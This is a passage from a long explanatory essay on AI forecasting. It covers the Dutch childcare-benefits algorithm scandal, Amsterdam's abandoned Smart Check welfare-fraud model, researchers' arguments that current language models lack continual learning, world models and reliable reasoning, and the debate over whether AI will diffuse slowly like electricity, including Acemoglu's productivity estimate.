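The number of victims is still disputed. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that the government has recognised more than 43,000 of the 69,000 people who applied for compensation as victims. In June, however, NRC reported that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents. The ministry did not explicitly deny this but replied that nobody could reach a sound conclusion without reassessing every file, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen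 onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If about 20,000 parents were wrongly recognised, there are still more than 20,000 genuine victims, but the compensation scheme also made a great many wrong decisions.

The algorithm was one of several causes of the scandal. Amnesty International calls it a small but important part and also blames harsh laws, rigid readings of them and officials who ignored warnings. If the authorities had picked parents at random, they would have avoided the model's bias, but a parent who had forgotten a signature would still have faced a crushing bill.

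The benefits agency stopped its intensive checks in 2020 and began to bring them back in stages in 2025. The government says that, partly because of this gap, it has no figures for how much money it loses to fraud and error, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026).

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to learn from the scandal. In 2019 it began to design Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications needed investigation. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more errors, and it expected to save €2.4 million a year. It also gave journalists unusual access to the system. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the most detailed account of what they found.

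Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses they had on file, and it flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age. They also chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to particular facts. But leaving out nationality didn't make the model neutral, because other facts can be correlated with it. The first version produced these results:

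| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were blameless | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Smart Check was harder on foreigners by the first three measures but harder on Dutch people by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. No imperfect model can make all of these measures equal when investigators find problems more often in one group than in another, so somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters most. Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

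To close the gap, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases with real problems counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant was Western. The city did the reverse for cases without problems. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny.

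In 2023 the city ran Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the improvements disappeared. The model flagged more people than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The bias also reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than foreigners to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The city ended the project that November, after spending an estimated €535,000. Smart Check's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still contains the claim that it selects cases better than staff do, but lists the system as out of use.

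The model flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would easily have fixed this. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, although chance may account for some of it in a pilot of this size.

When Amsterdam dropped the model, it went back to its caseworkers. The city's tests had found that they were also biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, told the journalists that he found this part of the decision difficult. His objection is reasonable, because the pilot gave the city good reason to stop using this model but didn't show that the old process was fair.

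### Predicting what people will do

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, thought Smart Check was a bad idea from the start. He questions whether a government may use past data to judge future behaviour that nobody can predict. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan broaden this objection to cover decisions about individuals based on machine-learning predictions of what will happen to them. They argue that the predictions are often inaccurate and that even good accuracy, which supporters usually cite in defence of such systems, wouldn't make the decisions legitimate.

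One of their reasons is that the data often measure the wrong thing. A court may want to know who will commit a crime, but its records show only whom the police arrested. Another is that the people a system judges may differ from the people in its training data. Many outcomes also depend on events that haven't happened yet, so data about the present can't reveal them. Even with a correct prediction, officials still have to decide what to do. If a defendant is likely to miss a court date, a judge could order detention, but a text message reminder might work just as well. Finally, people need a real chance to contest decisions about them, and providing one takes up staff time that the software was supposed to save.

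Amsterdam had some of these problems. Its training data recorded investigators' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective, and the people in that data were not typical applicants. But the objection to predicting the future applies less well to Smart Check than de Zwart suggests. An investigator can check whether an application contains an error, while nobody can yet check whether a prisoner will commit another crime after release. A city also has to choose which applications to investigate unless it investigates all of them, as Amsterdam did until 2007 by sending someone to every applicant's home. The case against prediction is therefore much stronger for parole decisions than for checking applications.

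If some futures are unpredictable because the necessary information doesn't exist yet, a superintelligence couldn't predict them either. This is a good reason to keep such predictions out of courtrooms, but it is little evidence about whether a machine could do the rest of human intellectual work. Smart Check is even less, since nobody expected a small statistical model with 15 inputs to become a general intelligence.

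Machine-written text and phishing are more relevant because they come from the same general-purpose models that companies hope to turn into AGI. But someone who expected AGI by 2035 and someone who expected it never to arrive would both have predicted spam and scams. The harm to a family that lost its home over a missing signature is the same whichever view is right, and it is not evidence that AI will stop at tools of this kind.

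## The argument that current methods lack something general intelligence needs

Several of the best-known critics of large language models are AI researchers who think a machine could have general intelligence but don't expect companies to get there by scaling language models. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build an alternative. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded Oak Lab to build a different one. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles. Marcus wants neural networks to work alongside explicit symbols. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, is only partly a skeptic. He has listed many things language models lack, but he thinks they are a sensible place to start.

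The critics' complaints come down to five alleged gaps:

| What current systems allegedly lack | Why it would matter | Who stresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning after training ends | People get better at a job by doing it | Sutton, Karpathy |
| Lasting memory | Long projects depend on what happened weeks ago | Karpathy |
| Learning from few examples | New situations come with little data | Chollet |
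| A model of the physical world | Sensible action requires foreseeing its results | LeCun, Sutton |
| Reliable reasoning | One mistake can ruin a long task | LeCun, Marcus |

### Learning on the job

A good employee is more useful after six months than on the first day because they have learned on the job. A language model's parameters are the same after six months, so it improves only as far as its notes allow. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who has spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his show, thinks this limitation matters more than anything managers do. He wrote in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that large companies hadn't transformed their work with AI because it is hard to get ordinary humanlike labour out of the models.

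In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says more bluntly that it is weird to claim PhD-level expertise for something that no longer learns. Javed, his co-founder, gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the internal sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years their brains replace a skill that had worked for decades, and they learn to walk by watching their feet.

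Developers can answer that a model does learn after release, from the text in its context window, which is the text it can take into account at once. Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, an interview from October 2025, contrasts the information a model keeps from training with what it keeps from a prompt. One version of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it stores roughly 0.07 bits per training token. When it reads a prompt, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data per token, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy therefore compares the parameters to a hazy recollection of something you read a year ago, and the context window to working memory. He says a model answers questions about a book much better if you paste in the relevant chapter.

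On this account, the models have an excellent working memory and a large but imprecise long-term memory, with no good way to move information between them. Written notes help. ARC Prize explains that its standard harness lets a model choose which notes to carry forward, and Astra did much better with OpenAI's own memory features than with that harness. But much of what people learn at work is hard to write down. An experienced nurse who can tell which patients are about to get worse couldn't put all of that knowledge in writing.

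The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it, but this can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task ruins an old skill. If a parameter's best value is 1 for the old task and 3 for the new one, training on the new task alone moves it to 3. A large network has room for both skills, but only if training doesn't change the parameters that the old skill needs. Pre-training mostly avoids the problem by mixing the data for different tasks together. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, does something similar when it updates its autocomplete model with large batches of data from many users. Javed complains that one user still can't teach the model something specific without competing with 100,000 others.

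Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". His cure has two parts. First, each parameter gets its own step size, which determines how far one example can move it, and the system learns these sizes as it goes. Most step sizes would be tiny, so old knowledge would survive. Second, the training software keeps adding new units with random parameters, because ordinary training uses up the variety a network starts with. Sutton and his colleagues have published an algorithm for the second part, called continual backprop, but Oak Lab still has to make the two parts work together at scale, which it hopes to do in the next couple of years. Javed doesn't think anyone could add the method to a finished model, though he says a developer could train a new foundation model with it. If he is right, OpenAI or Google could adopt the missing ingredient almost as easily as Oak Lab could.

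### Learning from few examples

Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words if a token averages three quarters of a word. A ten-year-old can hold a conversation after hearing about 110 million words, on the generous assumption of 30,000 words a day. Llama 3 was trained on about 100,000 times as many.

The comparison is a bit unfair to the model, which also learns law, medicine and many programming languages. The child also doesn't start from nothing. Karpathy points out that a zebra runs after its mother a few minutes after birth, so evolution must have built that ability in. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. He concludes that evolution mainly supplies a way of learning, and that people pick up the knowledge later. If so, the child's advantage is a better learning method, and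 nobody has yet worked out what it is.

Chollet builds on this kind of difference by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it through enough practice or built-in knowledge. Suppose two people play chess equally well, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent, provided neither began with an advantage. A fair test therefore has to account for what the test-taker already knew and how much it had practised, and include problems that differ from those it practised on.

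Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to meet these conditions. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format. Each puzzle uses grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Two to six worked examples show a grid before and after some change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that objects fall as if under gravity, or that everything except the largest shape disappears. Solvers need little beyond a grasp of objects, counting and simple geometry, so training on text from across the internet should be no great advantage. Practice shouldn't help much either, because the next puzzle has a different rule.

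But practice turned out to help a lot. Cognizant's researchers trained a tiny 75-million-parameter model on ARC puzzles and altered copies of them. After about four hours on a single chip, it solved about 76% of a public set from the first version of the test, but only about 17% on the second version. This model is not a general intelligence, so a high score on the original puzzles can come from the specialised practice that Chollet meant to exclude.

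The third version replaced the puzzles with interactive games, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes as a challenge to adapt on the fly. The leaderboard also shows each score alongside the cost per task, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems efficiently. This is in the spirit of Chollet's definition, but cost is a poor measure of experience. Computing gets cheaper even when no system gets better at learning, and the cost of playing a game excludes the trillions of tokens the model was trained on.

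### A model of the physical world

LeCun compares a child with a language model differently, and by his count a four-year-old has taken in more data than a typical model. According to Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con*, he assumes that the model trains on 20 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that visual data reach the brain at about 2 megabytes a second. Kiến Thức gives the child's total as nearly 100 terabytes, though the multiplication comes to about 115.

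Bytes are a crude measure, since a minute of staring at a wall produces many bytes but almost no new information. Children who are born blind miss all this visual data and still develop general intelligence, although they can explore through touch and hearing. LeCun's figures also fit poorly with Chollet's argument, because if children learn well thanks to having far more data than anyone noticed, developers may need different data more than a better way to learn.

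LeCun draws roughly that conclusion. In Seoul this October, he said that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and that no car can fully drive itself, though any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. He said that language "turns out to be easy" but the real world is not (*AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, The Korea Times, 2026). He grants that the models excel at coding and mathematics, and attributes this to the predictable sequences in those fields.

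His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence* (2026), a report on his September lecture in Paris, contrasts it with next-word prediction. A JEPA model instead predicts an abstract description of the world. Suppose x is a video clip and y is the clip that follows it. An encoder network turns x into a list of numbers, E(x), that describes the state of the scene. A second network, the predictor, takes E(x) and an action, a, and predicts the next state. Training reduces the distance between this prediction, P(E(x), a), and E(y), the encoder's description of what happened.

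The abstraction matters because most details of the world are both unpredictable and useless. If a ball rolls off a garden table, a model that had to predict every pixel would waste computation on the leaves moving in the background. An encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the ball's position and speed. But it could also leave out too much. If it turned every clip into the same list of zeros, the predictor would always be right, but its predictions would contain no information about the clips, so developers need training rules that keep the descriptions informative.

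A model like this could plan by trying out many sequences of actions on its predictor, without moving anything, and choosing the one whose predicted result came closest to the goal. LeCun made this point in an April lecture at Brown, where he also called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", according to Brown University (2026). Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* points to V-JEPA 2, a 2025 paper that applies the approach to video and to planning. The idea is attractive, and AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion, but investment is not evidence that either approach will reach human-level intelligence.

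How much this gap matters depends on what AGI has to do. A machine could do the full range of intellectual tasks and still be very bad at clearing a table, so robots and cars are not decisive examples. But the intellectual work of surgeons and engineers depends on knowing how physical things behave. Models get some of this knowledge from text, and developers can also train them on images and video, so the boundary between a language model and a world model may become less clear than LeCun's lectures suggest.

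Sutton thinks that text can't supply the missing knowledge. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, he says that a language model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. It mimics people, who have a model of the world. He also says that it has no goal, so nothing makes one answer right and another wrong. Patel objects that developers now give models goals, such as solving olympiad problems in mathematics. Sutton answers that mathematics is a special case because its rules are known in advance, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of real-world actions by trying them.

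This is a fair description of pre-training, but it seems less true of agents. When an agent runs a program and it crashes, the crash is a real consequence that developers can train on. It is unclear how many other real-world consequences they can collect as easily. Javed mentions a drone that flies by echolocation, like a bat. Nobody has written down how to do that, and he says no amount of artificial training data would help until human experts had solved the problem.

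### Reliable reasoning

LeCun has also argued that small mistakes will make language models fail at long tasks. If each step has an independent chance e of a mistake, and a single mistake spoils the result, a task of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
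| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

The arithmetic is right, but both assumptions are doubtful. Mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose a model misinterprets one job in ten, gets a tenth of that job's steps wrong, and does the other nine jobs perfectly. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes nine jobs in ten, however long they are.

A mistake also needn't ruin a task if somebody notices it. Programmers rarely write 1,000 correct lines in a row. They run the code, see it fail and fix it. If a model caught and repaired nine in ten of its own mistakes, its effective error rate would drop from 1% to 0.1%, and its chance of finishing 1,000 steps would rise from 0.004% to 37%. Patel describes models doing this in mathematics, where they write that an approach was wrong and start again with another. The reply is weaker when nothing reveals the mistake. For example, a false assumption on the first page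 of a legal memo can go unnoticed until the case reaches court.

Karpathy, who worked on self-driving cars at Tesla for about five years, calls progress in reliability a "march of nines". A reader in ctoth's *Andrej Karpathy*, a forum thread about his interview, quotes him as saying that going from 90% reliability to 99% takes as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, and that Tesla gained only two or three nines in his time there. He means this as a warning against being impressed by demonstrations. But combined with LeCun's formula, it is rather encouraging for people who expect AGI. Each extra nine cuts the error rate tenfold, which lets a system attempt tasks about ten times as long with the same odds of success. With steady work, the length of task a machine can finish would then grow exponentially.

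Marcus has a different explanation for unreliable reasoning. The rule for adding two numbers, column by column with a carry, works for numbers of any length because it applies to any digits. A network that has learned addition from examples may do well on similar sums and fail on longer ones. Developers get around this by letting the model write and run a short program. Marcus can reasonably count this as support for his view, since the program manipulates symbols exactly, although developers didn't have to give up language models to do it.

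### A dispute about route and date

Karpathy has changed his mind more visibly than the others. In October 2025 he said that agents "just don't work", that AGI was about a decade away, and that the remaining problems were difficult but tractable. He called the ten-year estimate an intuition from 15 years in the field and gave no calculation for it. He also called agents' code slop. By 26 December he was writing that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer (Alberto, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*, 2026). The following March, NewsX's *Who is Andrej Karpathy?* (2026) quoted him saying that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

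He joined Anthropic in May, so he now has an interest in the success of language models, but he had already changed his mind about coding by then. This October he said that work which would have taken some of the industry's most experienced people years now takes weeks, but that most professionals still see only a modest benefit, according to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*. He also expects the gains to transfer poorly to work that is hard to measure. "Anything that feels softer is, like, worse," he says in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*. His change of mind is good evidence that some gaps can narrow within months, at least in programming, where a computer can check the result.

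Sutton has moved less. In 2025 he called language a "small veneer" on the intelligence that people share with squirrels. In 2026 he described language models as an amazing scientific breakthrough and put language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", but he still thinks the rest must come from experience. Chollet's most quoted complaint is about a delay. He said in 2024 that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", and Afifi-Sabet (2026) reprinted the remark in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Chollet's reasons were that OpenAI had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their research and that excitement over language models had drawn attention away from other approaches.

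LeCun still holds that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," as he said in a podcast quoted by Fortune (2025). But that claim is about scaling alone, and companies already do more than scale. They train models with rewards, let them reason at length and connect them to tools and memory. If one of these additions filled a gap, LeCun could be right about scaling and the companies he criticises could still reach AGI first.

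The list of gaps does little to settle when AGI will arrive. Hassabis himself complains about three of the five in current systems, and he still expects AGI soon. He differs from the skeptics largely in his guess about how long the missing pieces will take to find.

Someone who is certain that current methods lack something can still expect AGI fairly soon, as long as few ideas are missing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AGI needs one new idea and that researchers have a 10% chance of finding it in any year. The chance that they find it within ten years is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If AGI needs three such ideas and each search is independent, the chance of finding them all in that time falls to 28%. Sutton thinks the gaps are connected. He says that continual learning "unlocks everything else", because a system that kept learning could also keep correcting its model of the world.

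Javed thinks a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning could run on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses, in five to ten years. Sutton supports this estimate by assuming that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which gives a hundredfold gain in ten years but only a tenfold gain in five. Even the upper end of Javed's range is no later than Karpathy's estimate of a decade.

In a later episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel, who had argued against Sutton, combined their two positions. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors based on Sutton's ideas. He compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end for civilisation.

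## The argument that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the critics of predictive optimization, think that the economy would take decades to change even if Patel is right that language models will reach AGI and then help to build something better. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, is mainly about diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and habits after its invention. Its argument therefore doesn't depend on any shortcoming in language models.

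Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, though readers often take the word to mean minor. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they use the word to reject a picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for the World Bank, Narayanan predicted that most human tasks will eventually consist of telling AI systems what to do and controlling them. He compared this to how the Industrial Revolution redefined work.

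*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects that the world Narayanan describes would be highly abnormal. The complaint about the title is fair, since that world would have transformative AI, only spread over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) concede that "AI as Technology" might have been a better name. They also say that their expectations about labour are on the aggressive side for people who study the economics of AI, and that only people in Silicon Valley could mistake them for skeptics.

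### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method from the products that people build with it, and they split diffusion into early adoption and the slower adaptation of organisations and laws. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, gives an example. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is a product, and diffusion happens when law firms take up the tool. Narayanan's talk attached limits to each stage:

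| Stage | Narayanan's example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Systems can do things before they can do them reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

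Invention may remain limited even as AI researchers publish more papers every year, because more papers don't necessarily mean more new ideas. Neural networks were out of favour for decades before they came to dominate the field. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a study of more than a billion citations in 241 subjects, which found that it is harder for new ideas to gain attention in fields that publish more.

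AI products take time to develop because a good test score is weak evidence that a system can do a job. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but practicing law is different from answering exam questions. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in internal tests. When hospitals used it, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

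Developers also need experience from real use to build the next version. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. A car company can't let its software learn by crashing repeatedly, so each improvement has to wait for careful road trials. That process has taken over two decades. If most valuable work resembles driving more than chess, faster invention will only mean that more inventions are waiting to be tested.

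Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people can have access to AI without using it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. This raised labour productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced 25% more than an hour without it. Narayanan and Kapoor also report that almost a year after OpenAI released its first models that reason at length, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day.

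Institutions are the slowest to adopt new technology. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks are obvious. In law, AI may even create extra work with no benefit to society. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many filings, each has more to answer, without bringing the court any closer to a just verdict.

### Electric motors in old factories

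Narayanan compares the spread of AI to the electrification of factories. According to the economic historian Paul David (1990), Edison and Swan introduced their light bulbs in 1879, and Edison's central power stations followed in 1881. But in 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Each figure took roughly two more decades to reach half. David (1989) remarked that people in 1900 could have said dynamos were "everywhere but in the economic statistics".

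A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long overhead shaft. Belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, which had to stand where the belts could reach. Many owners electrified by replacing the engine with a large motor and keeping the shafts and belts. Buteau explains in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that these owners spent more on equipment without producing much more.

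Larger gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and switch off the ones they weren't using. But the change often required a new building and managers who knew how to run it, and an owner whose steam plant still worked had good reason to wait.

The gains from steam were also slow to arrive. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that in the nineteenth century they came only after 1830, according to an IMF article (2025). Steam-powered industries were at first too small a part of the economy to have much effect on the whole, and workers had to move into factories before steam could bring its full benefits.

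An obvious weakness of the comparison is that an electric company had to build power stations and run wires to each factory, while AI reaches firms through computers and internet connections they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this but think it has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. They say it feels much faster because people have to decide whether to use a new capability as soon as they hear about it. In the 1990s, high prices gave people years to get used to the internet before they bought a computer.

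### Capability, power and AGI

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from its power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have nearly the same genes as people in the Stone Age but far more power, because of better tools and institutions. A brilliant new employee who can't sign contracts or spend money has very little power. A firm can similarly limit an AI system's access, monitor its work and require a person to approve its decisions. Since these limits lie outside the system, it can't remove them by improving its own design.

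Narayanan and Kapoor also don't treat AGI as a milestone, because if AI affects society only as people put it to use, nothing dramatic needs to happen on the day a model passes some threshold of ability. They think people might not be able to tell, even afterwards, that someone had built AGI, partly because the term is so vague. The release of Astra fits this view well, since OpenAI's president welcomed the "AGI era" and the people who run the relevant test disagreed.

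The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), doubts that capability and power will stay so separate. She writes that the most powerful people aren't usually the cleverest, but they hire physicists, and an AI system could hire people and other AI systems. She also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that no AI is usefully more intelligent than people working with AI. Garry Kasparov said something similar about chess after he lost to Deep Blue, and for years teams of humans and computers did beat computers alone, but she says that by about 2013 the human contributed nothing.

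Her chess example shows that keeping a person in the loop may stop being useful. A firm could still do it for safety, but it would be paying for a slower process that its competitors might avoid. *Lab vs. Life* describes the normal-technology thesis as both a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that AI won't soon become general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is to keep supervising AI even when it makes giving up supervision tempting. Someone could accept the prediction but be much less confident that people will make that choice.

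The thesis is also hard to test. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of it, because it concerns AI's impact and not its abilities. This is consistent, but it leaves only evidence that accumulates slowly. They do predict that the world of 2027 will look "pretty much like the world in 2025", and they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

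### Could AI do the work of adoption?

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that they look at the most cautious users of AI, when the boldest will determine how fast it spreads. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor needs meetings, a large budget, computer specialists and training for its doctors, but a doctor who wants a second opinion can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

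Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% a year earlier. The two surveys can't have measured the same thing, but they suggest caution about adoption figures that don't specify the task and how often people do it.

AI Futures Project also thinks AI is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that fitting it into existing work is nearly trivial. For example, a lawyer can consult it like a paralegal. According to *Lab vs. Life*, people who expect rapid change make a related argument. Firms had to restructure jobs to use earlier technologies, but a sufficiently capable AI might adapt itself to the job. An employer would give this "drop-in worker" an account and instructions, as it would a new remote employee, and the AI could read the company's manuals,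 write the missing software and train the staff.

This is the best reply to the electrification argument, but the first large electric motors were also drop-in replacements. They brought little gain because they required little reorganisation. An AI worker in an unchanged office would still have to wait for the same signatures and meetings. But power was a small part of most factories' costs, while wages are a large part of most firms' costs, so a drop-in worker could save an employer a lot even if nothing else about the office changed.

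AI could also weaken one of the limits described earlier, the need for slow real-world testing. Like LeCun, AI Futures Project points to how quickly teenagers learn to drive, but it concludes that machines need not take two decades of road trials to learn. If researchers close the gap Chollet describes and machines learn from few examples, each round of testing could be much shorter. The case for slow diffusion therefore depends partly on whether the technical gaps remain.

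The group's remaining argument is less convincing. The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and says that superintelligent systems could help cut red tape. They might, but this assumes that such systems already exist and that officials would listen to them, so it doesn't explain how AI would spread quickly before then.

oliviahelens accepts more of the slow-diffusion argument than her title suggests. If the question is whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, she thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong". But she says that slow institutions tell us about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. She would compare AI to smartphones and search engines, which spread in years, and she doubts that electricity is any guide to a technology that can replace thought. Her objection is mainly about where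 AI will end up. Narayanan and Kapoor could concede much of it and still be right about the next twenty years.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The economist Daron Acemoglu quantifies the case for slow change in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024, using a version of Hulten's theorem. Under this theorem, when some tasks become cheaper, productivity across the economy rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the average cost saving. If tasks that make up 10% of the economy become 20% cheaper, productivity rises by about 2%.

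An earlier study of translators, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), explains that Acemoglu's estimate multiplies four numbers:

1. AI could affect 19.9% of tasks.
2. Firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years. Multiplying 0.199 by 0.23 gives 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would reduce the labour cost of these tasks by 27%.
4. Labour accounts for about 57% of the cost of the tasks, and equipment and other capital for the rest. Multiplying 0.27 by 0.57 gives a total saving of 15.4%.

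The final step is to multiply 0.046 by 0.154, which gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. Acemoglu's 2024 figure was 0.66%, which the same calculation gives with a labour share of about 53%. If pay rose in line with productivity, someone earning $50,000 would earn about $330 a year more by the end of the decade. Total output would rise by closer to 1%, according to MIT Sloan, because firms also invest more when they become more productive, compared with the 7% Goldman Sachs had predicted.

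Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66% is too high, because most evidence on savings comes from tasks that are easy for AI. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he says, "I don't think we should belittle 0.5 percent in 10 years," but he calls that disappointing compared with what the industry promises.

Each input is open to question. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm may need a system built for its own use. The developer of a general-purpose model can spread the development cost over millions of customers. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* estimates that AI could affect 40% of labour income, about twice Acemoglu's figure.

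The 27% saving also leaves out future improvements in AI. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, in which those with AI were 1.81 times as productive as those without it. Each year of model progress cut the time a task took by 8%. At that rate, after five years, the midpoint of the decade, a task would take 66% as long as with today's models. That is 0.66 ÷ 1.81, or 36%, of the time it would take without AI, a saving of 64%.

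The table puts these figures into Acemoglu's formula. The last row uses invented numbers for an AGI that can do most office work cheaply.

| Inputs | Tasks AI could affect | Share profitable to automate | Labour saving | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton's exposure | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.4% |
| Improving models | 19.9% | 23% | 64% | 1.7% |
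| Both changes | 40% | 23% | 64% | 3.3% |
| Hypothetical AGI | 60% | 90% | 90% | 28% |

AGI would raise the first three inputs, producing a gain of 28% over ten years, about forty times Acemoglu's estimate. That would add about 2.5 percentage points to growth each year, which would be remarkable for a rich country but not explosive.

However, the formula may not apply to AGI at all. Hulten's theorem works best for small changes, and it covers only savings on tasks that people already do. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that Acemoglu claims to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ways AI could affect it. A machine that discovered a new battery or drug would contribute far more than the researcher's salary it saved. Acemoglu's estimate is reasonable for bounded tools, but it isn't evidence that AI will remain a bounded tool, because he assumed that when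 he chose the inputs.

### Explosive growth and its bottlenecks

At the other extreme, some economists consider whether AI could accelerate growth as the Industrial Revolution did. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask in *Explosive growth from AI automation* whether it could speed up growth about tenfold. Raising annual growth from 3% to 30% would cut the time an economy takes to double from 23 years to under three.

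Their argument starts from the fact that a country can build more machines whenever it likes but can't build more people. If a workshop has ten workers and ten machines, an eleventh machine adds little, which is why investment alone doesn't keep raising growth. But if AI can do the workers' jobs, the workshop can also buy AI to run each new machine.

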